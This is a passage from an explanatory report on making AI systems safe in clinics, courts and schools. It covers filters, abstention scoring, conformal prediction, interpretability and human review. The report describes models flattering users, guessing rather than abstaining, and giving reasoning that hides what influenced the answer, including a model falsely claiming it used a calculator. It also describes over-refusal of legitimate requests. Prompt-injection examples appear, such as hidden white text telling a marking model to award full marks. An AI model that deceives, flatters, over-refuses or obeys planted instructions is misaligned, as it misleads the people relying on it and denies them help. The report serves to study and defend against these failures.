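| Output checks | Software confirms that the cited page exists and contains the quoted words, and a second model checks that it supports the answer | Invented sources and altered quotations | Missing warnings, and correct answers to the wrong question |

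The system then releases the reply, refuses, or hands the conversation to an adviser. If the tenant hasn't given the date of the notice, it should first ask for the date. If the letter says that bailiffs are coming tomorrow, it should hand over at once and pass on the transcript, so that she doesn't have to start again.

Most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which are the hardest errors for output checks to catch because there is no false sentence to flag. The charity could give the checker a list of what every eviction answer must include, such as the deadline and a helpline number.

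Layered checks work best when they fail in different ways. If input screening misses 10% of dangerous requests and the output check misses 10% of those, 1% get through. But if both use similar models and the same odd phrasing gets past both, the figure could be close to 10%. Pairing a model-based check with a simple rule is therefore probably better than using two model-based checks. The Department for Education expects school filters to handle misspellings, abbreviations, images and several languages, all of which can get past a filter built on a list of English words.

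A filter is also less reliable against repeated attempts. If it stops 95% of attempts to get forbidden material, a pupil who tries 20 different wordings has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. A supplier can count blocked attempts and alert a member of staff after the third.

### Long conversations, hidden instructions and flattery

Researchers have repeatedly found three failures that get past these layers. How often each occurs depends heavily on the model, its instructions and the test, so a deployer has to measure the failure rates in its own product.

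In a long conversation, a model can follow its instructions less closely because they make up a shrinking share of the text it is processing and its own earlier replies influence the next one. An AI tutor that has given half of one solution, for example, is more likely to give all of the next. Developers can repeat the instructions at intervals, limit the length of a conversation and screen the whole exchange instead of only the latest message. The Department for Education expects filtering to remain effective throughout a conversation.

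Documents can also carry hidden instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The model receives the deployer's instructions, the user's message and any documents as one stream of tokens, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. A pupil could hide an instruction to award full marks in an essay by writing it in white text on a white background. An opponent in a lawsuit could hide a line in a contract telling the model to leave out a clause. Software can strip out invisible text, but an instruction in ordinary sentences is harder to remove. Restricting what the system can do after it reads an outsider's document is safer than relying on such filters. If a marking tool needs a teacher's approval to change the gradebook, it may still suggest the wrong mark, but the teacher can reject it before it is recorded.

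The third failure is sycophancy, in which the model puts agreeing with the user ahead of being accurate. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A doctor who writes "I think this is viral, do you agree?" may get a different answer from one who only lists the symptoms. A model may also abandon a correct answer when the user asks whether it is sure.

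A clinic can test how often a user's opinion changes the model's answer by running each case three times, once with the user suggesting the right diagnosis, once with a wrong one and once with none. If a second model checks the draft, it should receive the facts of the case without the user's opinion.

### When silence beats an answer

None of these limits helps when a request is legitimate but the model doesn't know the answer. The model then needs to abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person.

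*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess instead of admitting uncertainty. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

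Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as an admission of ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

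p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and at t = 0.9 it is 9. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering. One that is 80% likely to be right loses a point on average.

This invented example shows how a threshold affects the handling of 1,000 questions. The model has a 99% chance of being right on 500 of them, 92% on 200, 80% on 150 and 50% on the other 150.

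| The model answers if its chance of being right is above | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 126 | 12.6% | 874 | −260 |
| 75% | 850 | 51 | 6.0% | 799 | 340 |
| 90% | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 679 | 490 |
| 95% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 495 | 450 |

The model that always answers ranks first on the usual score, although it makes six times as many mistakes as the model with a 90% threshold. But the model with the 90% threshold also withholds 195 answers that would have been right.

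The table assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If the model were right on only 80% of the questions where its confidence was 92%, the error rate at the 90% threshold would be 6.4%, more than twice the figure in the table. A deployer therefore has to check calibration before choosing a threshold.

Developers can use the same scoring in training, by rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. However, *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty trains a model to use a single confidence threshold. A hospital might want a threshold of 99% for drug doses and 70% for suggested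 leaflet wording. The paper describes a way to train one model to follow whatever threshold it is given.

### Conformal prediction

A threshold depends on the model's confidence, which may be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses past cases to correct for this. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose a clinic has 99 past cases with known diagnoses, which statisticians call the calibration set. The clinic scores each case by subtracting from 1 the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a higher score means the model did worse. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.85. For each new patient, it keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

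If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 80% and every other diagnosis at most 12%, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives three diagnoses probabilities of 40%, 35% and 20%, the set contains all three, and the software can pass the case to a doctor.

The guarantee comes from the rank of the new case's score. If the new case resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad model will produce large, unhelpful sets. However, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference (*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, 2024).

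Even when this condition holds, the 90% guarantee is only an average over all patients, so the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 94% of a majority group and only 54% of a minority that makes up a tenth of patients. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true figure for a particular clinic will often be about three percentage points above or below 90%.

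The guarantee also does not limit the error rate among the answers that a system releases. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) treats that rate as a separate target. Suppose the clinic releases an answer only when the set contains one diagnosis, which happens for 600 of 1,000 patients. If 100 sets lack the right diagnosis and 90 of those are single-diagnosis sets, 15% of the released answers are wrong. Free text has no short list of possible answers, so developers first have to generate several candidate answers or split one answer into separate claims.

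### When live cases differ

The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the calibration cases. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five conventional classifiers to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in Vellore, India, and calibrated them on 60 patients. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 80% to 98% of the time for other patients from the same hospital, but only 21% to 25% for 97 patients from a Boston hospital.

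This was a deliberately harsh test of small models of older kinds. About 63% of the Indian patients had kidney disease, compared with 24% of those in Boston, and seven of the 24 measurements were missing from the Boston records. Eniolade filled the gaps with typical values from India. A language model that reads ordinary notes might cope better with missing measurements.

More worryingly, the sets often gave no warning of errors. One classifier returned a single answer for every Boston patient and was wrong for about three-quarters of them. Software that referred only multiple-answer sets to a doctor would have referred none of these cases. Another classifier returned an empty set for about half the patients, which could at least have prompted a referral to a doctor.

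The cases a system receives can change even if it stays in the same hospital. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines failures linked to COVID-19, which changed the data that existing systems received.

*C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound on how fast the guarantee weakens as live cases move away from the calibration cases. In its tests of a small language model calibrated on school maths, the results stayed above the bound even on very different questions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new one, and comes closer to the target than the standard method on a general knowledge benchmark. But a hospital can't know in advance how much its future patients will differ from its calibration cases, so it should calibrate on its own recent cases and recalibrate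 when its patients or record-keeping change.

### A model that talks and rules that decide

For some decisions, the deployer can avoid relying on the model's judgement. The model talks with the person and turns their words into data, and ordinary software applies fixed rules to that data to decide the dose or other action.

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, works this way. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad. According to the app's clearance documents (FDA, 2025, K253281), its dosing instructions depend solely on a protocol set by the patient's healthcare provider. Unless the provider chooses otherwise, a dose can change by at most 20% at a time. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The company can make certain changes without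 a new application, but according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, they must keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic", which means the same data must always produce the same dose.

Fixed rules can still produce a wrong dose from wrong data. Suppose a patient takes 20 units of insulin, and the app records her blood sugar as 210 when she said 110. The rules may then wrongly raise her dose, but the 20% limit caps it at 24 units. The app could read the number back to her, or take it directly from a connected glucose meter. Vague symptoms are harder to handle. If she says she feels "a bit wobbly" and the model doesn't record a symptom, the app won't lock.

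The FDA cleared the UpDoc app on 23 December 2025 without clinical testing. The agency relied on the app's similarity to an existing insulin-dosing product and on tests of the software, its security and how safely people could use it.

The government told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised no generative AI device, which conflicts with UpDoc's account. In June 2026 UpDoc announced what it describes as the first clearance for medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA's documents describe a "Conversation Service" but don't mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* relies partly on an UpDoc patent, which describes a language model for the conversation and a separate clinical algorithm for the dose. The FDA's records confirm that it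 cleared a conversational app with fixed dosing rules, but the evidence that the cleared version contains a language model comes from UpDoc.

The best evidence for this kind of design comes from a trial that didn't use a language model. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults to usual care or to a rule-based program on an Amazon smart speaker. Vakili is now UpDoc's chief executive. Half the patients who used the program reached their best insulin dose within 15 days, while fewer than half of those in usual care reached it during the eight-week trial. This is probably because the program adjusted doses more often, an average of 7.3 times per patient compared with 1.6 in usual care. Neither group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but 32 patients are too few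 to rule out rare harm.

Fixed rules would also suit the tenant's question about her deadline. The model could ask for the type and date of the notice, and software could calculate the deadline from a table that a housing lawyer keeps up to date. Fixed rules would be much less useful for feedback on an essay, because nobody can write the right answer as a table.

UpDoc may go beyond fixed rules. In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system. Evidence about fixed dosing rules would be of little use to regulators assessing a system that makes its own clinical decisions.

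### The harm of refusing too much

Every limit also blocks some legitimate requests. Suppose 20 of 10,000 messages to a clinic's chatbot are dangerous, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It stops 18 dangerous messages and about 200 harmless ones. If the clinic adds a second filter with the same false-alarm rate, the two together could block nearly 400 harmless messages.

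Restrictions will block some people with serious needs. A barrister may need a summary of a violent assault, a pupil may be studying genocide for a history exam, and a teenager may want to know whether a contraceptive still works after a missed pill. People who get a refusal may give up or turn to a general chatbot without the deployer's safeguards. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) notes that, under official safeguarding guidance for English schools, "over blocking" must not lead to unreasonable restrictions.

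The scoring rule for abstention can take this harm into account. It gives silence a score of 0, but silence is costly for a tenant who must respond to the court today. If a wrong answer costs L points and silence costs c, answering pays when

p > (L − c)/(1 + L)

With L = 9 and c = 0, the threshold is 90%, as before. If the system loses 2 points for staying silent, the threshold falls to 70%. The right threshold therefore depends partly on who else can help. A hospital could reasonably set a high threshold while a pharmacist is on duty to take over, and a lower one for some questions at night, when the nurse would otherwise have to guess.

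Handing over every doubtful case also takes staff time. In the earlier table, a threshold of 90% leaves 300 of 1,000 questions for people to answer, which is 25 hours of work at five minutes each. If the deployer hasn't hired anyone to do it, users whose questions are handed over will wait and still get no answer.

A system can often help without answering the risky part of a question. If it can't work out a tenant's deadline, it can still show her where to find the date on her letter and give her the number of a helpline that is open now. When a school product blocks something, the Department for Education expects it to explain why in language that suits the pupil's age. A pupil with a legitimate question can then rephrase it or ask a teacher.

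Deployers should test for over-refusal as carefully as for dangerous answers. Nurses, lawyers and teachers can supply real questions that look alarming but deserve an answer, and deployers can rerun them whenever they tighten a filter. Without this test, a system that refuses more and more questions will appear to be getting safer, because it will give fewer wrong answers.

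## Interpretability and explanations

Interpretability is the attempt to find out how a model arrives at its answers. A hospital can test and filter those answers without knowing how the model produced them. People use the term "interpretability" for four different things, and good results for one are only weak evidence of good results for the others. The important property for all four is faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what produced the output.

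| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | How to test faithfulness | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Structured facts, such as age and blood pressure | A result and the rules or sums behind it | Change a fact or a rule and see whether the result follows | Free text, images and very long lists of rules |
| After-the-fact explanation | A finished output and its input | The inputs that mattered most, or a written justification | Remove those inputs and see whether the output changes | It shows which inputs mattered but not why |
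| Stated reasoning | A question | Step-by-step text before the answer | Plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it | It leaves out some influences |
| Study of internal workings | The model's internal activity on one prompt | A map of intermediate steps, or a warning signal | Suppress a step and see whether the answer changes | The map covers only part of the model |

### Readable models

In a readable model, the explanation is the calculation that produced the result. *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a system, tried on dengue, that compares a patient's findings with a reference description of the disease. Its explanation lists the matches, rules and score that determined the result, so a doctor who disagrees can point to the rule they think is wrong.

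Such a system needs someone to turn the patient's story into structured facts before it can be used. Some developers have therefore tried to make language models interpretable by passing their computation through a layer of named concepts, called a concept bottleneck. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Steerling-8B, which has 33,732 medical concepts in this layer, spotted hazards such as overdoses and drug interactions. If the concepts determined the answers, changing those linked to hazards should have changed the answers in a sensible direction. The best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had detected, which was no better than changing concepts at random. Nearly all the concepts stayed close to zero, so the answers probably depended mostly on other computations in the model. A model with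 labelled concepts may therefore still be hard to interpret.

### After-the-fact explanations

SHAP, a popular method for explaining a finished prediction, estimates how much each input contributed. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of a dangerous condition at 10% to begin with, 20% if she has high blood pressure, 15% if she is pregnant and 55% if both are true. Blood pressure adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, an average of 25. Pregnancy adds 5 or 35, an average of 20. The explanation correctly divides the 45-point rise, but a doctor who sees only "blood pressure 25, pregnancy 20" can't tell that neither matters much without the other.

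*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) points out that methods showing which inputs mattered do not show which concepts the model has learned. A heat map on a chest X-ray, for example, may highlight part of a lung without showing whether the model responded to fluid, a scar or a smudge on the image.

After giving an answer, a language model can write a justification that is just as fluent for a wrong answer as for a right one. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that most explanation methods are attempts to make a system look more interpretable than it is.

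### What stated reasoning leaves out

The reasoning that many models write out before answering is not always a complete record of how they reached their conclusion. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

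Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a second model judged whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The second model found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% for individual models. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hints more often.

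How often a hint's influence was acknowledged in the reasoning depended heavily on the type of hint. The rate was 79% for a stolen answer key, 54% for an expert's opinion, and 36% for a false claim that the model had already chosen the hinted answer. This is a problem in clinics, where a doctor is much more likely to mention a colleague's opinion than a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. When Young instead used a method that relied first on keywords, the rate for expert opinions rose from 54% to 97%. A model can mention an expert's opinion in its reasoning without acknowledging that the opinion decided its answer. Some models may also have switched answers by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

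Users often see even less than the judges did. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*).

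Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it on standard benchmarks, for example when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) turned models' written diagnoses into diagrams of findings, diagnoses and evidence. The diagnoses were strong, but the researchers found no evidence that the reasoning followed a consistent pattern across similar cases. This isn't necessarily a fault, since there can be several good routes to one diagnosis, but a doctor who has checked the reasoning in one case can't assume that the model will reason the same way in the next.

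A model's stated reasoning is still worth reading because it may contain an error the doctor can check, such as a wrong dose or a misread test result. The doctor learns much less from reasoning that looks flawless, because it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside the model

Researchers have to look at the model's internal activity to find influences that the text leaves out. This is hard because a single artificial neuron usually has many unrelated functions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by training a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The substitute has 30 million "features", many of which become active for one recognisable idea, such as a symptom. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activity of the others, discard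 the weak links and group related features by hand. This method is called circuit tracing, and the resulting map is called an attribution graph.

In their main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The prompt asks which one other symptom to ask about, and the model answers "visual disturbances". The graph shows these steps:

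1. Features for pregnancy, the abdominal pain, the headache, high blood pressure and the liver results become active.
2. Together they activate features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word does not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure.
3. Features for a rival explanation, disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts, become active at the same time.
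4. The preeclampsia features activate features for its other signs, including disturbed vision and protein in the urine.
5. Those features raise the probability of the matching words, which are the model's two most likely answers.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it against the real model by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The features for its symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common sign of the rival diagnosis. This is good evidence that the model's answer depended on an internal representation of preeclampsia. The model could describe the same dependence in a written explanation, but the description would not test whether it exists.

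Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to detect false accounts of the model's reasoning. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. When the prompt suggested an answer, the graph showed that the model worked backwards from it.

The researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. In another medical example, they couldn't tell whether the model had really weighed two heart conditions against each other. They warn that their work doesn't justify trusting medical answers without an expert. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that the preeclampsia graph can justify only "local" trust, for that type of diagnosis in that type of case.

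Automation is making part of the work faster. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping. In 97 of 100 prompts that required an intermediate step, such as finding the state before naming its capital, the model recovered that step. They then annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had another model pick out the interesting ones for people to review. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds small graphs for individual sentences of a model's reasoning to find where the text and the internal activity disagree. Automation makes it practical to examine many more cases, but the graphs are still approximations.

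### Internal warning signals

A clinic doesn't need a complete account of how a model works internally if the model's internal activity can at least indicate that an answer is probably wrong. Researchers look for such signs by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on that activity.

Basu and colleagues trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general model, using 400 triage cases, of which 144 contained a hazard. The best probe had a discrimination score of 0.98, so it nearly always ranked a hazard above a harmless case. The model's written answers flagged only 45% of the hazards, or 73% by a more careful count. The researchers conclude that the model "knows" about hazards that it fails to report.

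The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The probe learned from doctors' labels for these cases, and the model did not. Also, 132 of the 144 hazards came from cases that a doctor wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient messages. A probe that only recognised which cases the doctor had written would score about 0.83 without detecting any hazards.

Researchers who find a signal may also be unable to use it to correct the model. The best of three methods for adjusting Qwen's internal activity corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards but made the model miss four of the 65 it had detected. The researchers suggest using a probe as an independent alarm that alerts a person, which seems more promising.

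This alarm is worth building only if it adds enough to simpler checks, such as the probabilities of the chosen words or agreement between repeated answers. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined several such checks and then added internal signals. With Llama 3.1 8B, discrimination between correct and incorrect answers rose from 0.769 to 0.808 on multiple-choice questions but only from 0.971 to 0.975 on an open-ended task. The questions were about cybersecurity and the models were small, so the gains may differ for a large model in a hospital.

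Probes can also fail when the data change. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that a standard probe trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.63 on another set, where 0.5 is guessing, even though the model was the same. An improved version scored 0.75. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of several turns. Most patient records are long, and most chats with patients have several turns. But in *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe trained once still beat the model's own confidence in all six models when researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering information.

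Most deployers can't build a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, because commercial services usually return only text. Developers can examine this activity in their own models, as Anthropic did to study evaluation awareness. A hospital that wants an alarm based on internal activity has to run a downloadable model itself or persuade the developer to supply the alarm.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

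Even a faithful explanation is useful as a safeguard only if people make better decisions with it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023, before chatbots were common in medicine. Hospital clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. They were 73% accurate without AI. An ordinary AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who saw the biased model's explanations were still less accurate than without AI, even though the explanations openly highlighted irrelevant details such as low bone density, as the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled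 by biased AI, despite explanations* reports.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which might work better than a heat map. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

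Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors correct the model's errors, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists who saw its reasoning also got better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw the diagnosis alone. When they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they adopted a wrong top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time.

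Palod and colleagues studied people who couldn't check the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems with an AI answer that was wrong half the time, and paid them extra for judging it correctly. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the study's precision and recall.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
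|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe reasoning and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative. This seems too harsh on the full reasoning, which made people accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. But only the arguments for and against helped people reject wrong answers, and with 25 people in each group, a six-point difference could be due to chance.

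Explanations worked much better in a study that used questions from the US law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only the AI's answer recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. Those who also saw its explanation recovered 47.5% of the time, and they agreed with its correct answers more often. This is probably because the questions test how well people read a written argument, so they can check the explanation against the text. Readers who don't know physics can't check an explanation of a physics problem this way.

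An explanation is therefore most useful when it points to something the reader can check, such as a line in the patient's record or a paragraph of a judgment. Even with such explanations, people in the admission-test study missed about half of the AI's mistakes.

### Is interpretability necessary?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An after-the-fact explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate on structured data. In one of her examples, three rules about age, sex and past offences are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, at predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again.

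Readable models can also expose dangerous errors. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model of pneumonia deaths that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using it would therefore have improved the model's accuracy on the same hospital's records. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have discharged some of its most vulnerable patients.

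The main limit of Rudin's proposal is that nobody has a readable model that can summarise a hospital stay or discuss an essay. The proposal works best for narrow decisions inside a larger system. In UpDoc, for example, fixed rules determine insulin doses while a language model handles the conversation.

According to Basu and colleagues, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues call current explanations in healthcare a "false hope" because they don't reliably show when a model is wrong about a particular patient, and would put more weight on thorough testing. Jabbour's study supports this view. However, an explanation that is too unreliable to use for one patient can still help developers find a fault that recurs across thousands, such as a model's reliance on bone density instead of the lungs.

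The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations can also be wrong. Doctors used to give heart attack patients certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives, but a trial found that the drugs increased deaths. On this view, a hospital should judge a model by whether it works, which a good trial shows better than any explanation.

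The usual objection to relying on trials alone is that they cover only the conditions tested. Aspirin is the same molecule in every country and every year, but a deployed model changes with each update, and users can ask it things that never came up in the trial. The Penda trial, for instance, tested one version of one tool in 16 Nairobi clinics. Understanding how a model works can help predict how it will perform elsewhere. If doctors know that a model rates patients with asthma as low risk because those patients received intensive care, they know not to trust that rating where patients don't get such care.

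London's argument is stronger for deciding whether to deploy a general-purpose model today, because current methods explain too few of the model's answers to replace a trial. The reply matters most for rare failures and new conditions, where trials are weakest. *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* suggests a middle position in which an opaque but accurate model is acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk treatment needs a full justification. But a justification helps patients only if it reveals errors. Basu and colleagues want regulators to demand evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that they do. A supplier that counts explanations as a safeguard should therefore have to show that its users catch more errors with them than without them.

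### The reasons people are owed

The pregnant woman in Anthropic's example needs to know what her doctor suspects, how sure the doctor is and what her options are. Even a perfect map of the model's features would be of little use to her. A litigant needs to know which facts and rules decided the case so that she can appeal, and a pupil needs to know which parts of the mark scheme his essay missed. These explanations are justifications, which people can test against medical evidence, the law or the mark scheme without knowing what happened inside a model or a judge's mind.

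A model's justification can hide the real cause of its decision. If a marking model takes off marks for second-language phrasing but writes that the essay "lacks a clear argument", the pupil will dispute the criticism of the argument instead of the penalty for phrasing. The school can test for this without access to the model's internal workings by having it mark two versions of an essay that differ only in phrasing.

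EU data protection law, like the UK's, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the procedure and principles it applied, but doesn't have to disclose the algorithm (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), if the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to a court or regulator to assess.

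The court also indicated that it may be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A deployer can test this with a language model by changing one fact and running the case several times, because the answer may vary even when the facts stay the same. Describing the procedure and principles behind a result is harder. A credit-scoring company can usually say which factors its formula uses and how much each counts, but a school that marks essays with a chatbot has no such formula. If the school asks the chatbot why it gave a mark, the chatbot generates an explanation that may not reflect how it produced the mark.

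Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by a decision that used an AI system's output, even if a person made the decision. They can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses in Annex III, including exam marking and emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient whose doctor relied on diagnostic software would therefore have to look to medical law for an explanation.

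A teacher can explain and defend a mark with her own reasons only if she has read the essay, not just approved the model's mark.

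## Human review

Human review means a person checks a model's output and can change or reject it. Most plans for using AI in hospitals, courts and schools include it, and they usually assume it works. If a hospital counts on a doctor to catch nine in ten harmful errors and she catches only two, eight times as many errors reach patients as the hospital planned for.

### What a reviewer needs

Human review requires enough time, which is the easiest condition to check. Reading 150 essays at five minutes each takes twelve and a half hours, so a teacher with one free afternoon can't review them all. The reviewer also needs to be competent at the task, because someone who couldn't have marked the essay will rarely spot a bad mark.

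A reviewer needs information that didn't come from the model. A doctor who reads only a model's summary of a hospital stay can tell whether the summary makes sense, but she needs the patient's record to notice that it leaves out a blood thinner. A reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the model, in practice as well as in policy. If a nurse has to write a justification each time he rejects a recommendation but can accept one with a click, he will probably accept more than he should.

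Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Reviewers also need a reason to suspect that a particular output is wrong, and no rule can easily give them one. Someone who has approved 200 correct summaries in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

### Better tools and less careful reviewers

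Suppose, for illustration, that a tool errs in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The developer then cuts the error rate to 2%, and the reviewers, who now seldom see a mistake, catch only 20% of the errors.

| Tool's error rate | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Cases that go out wrong |
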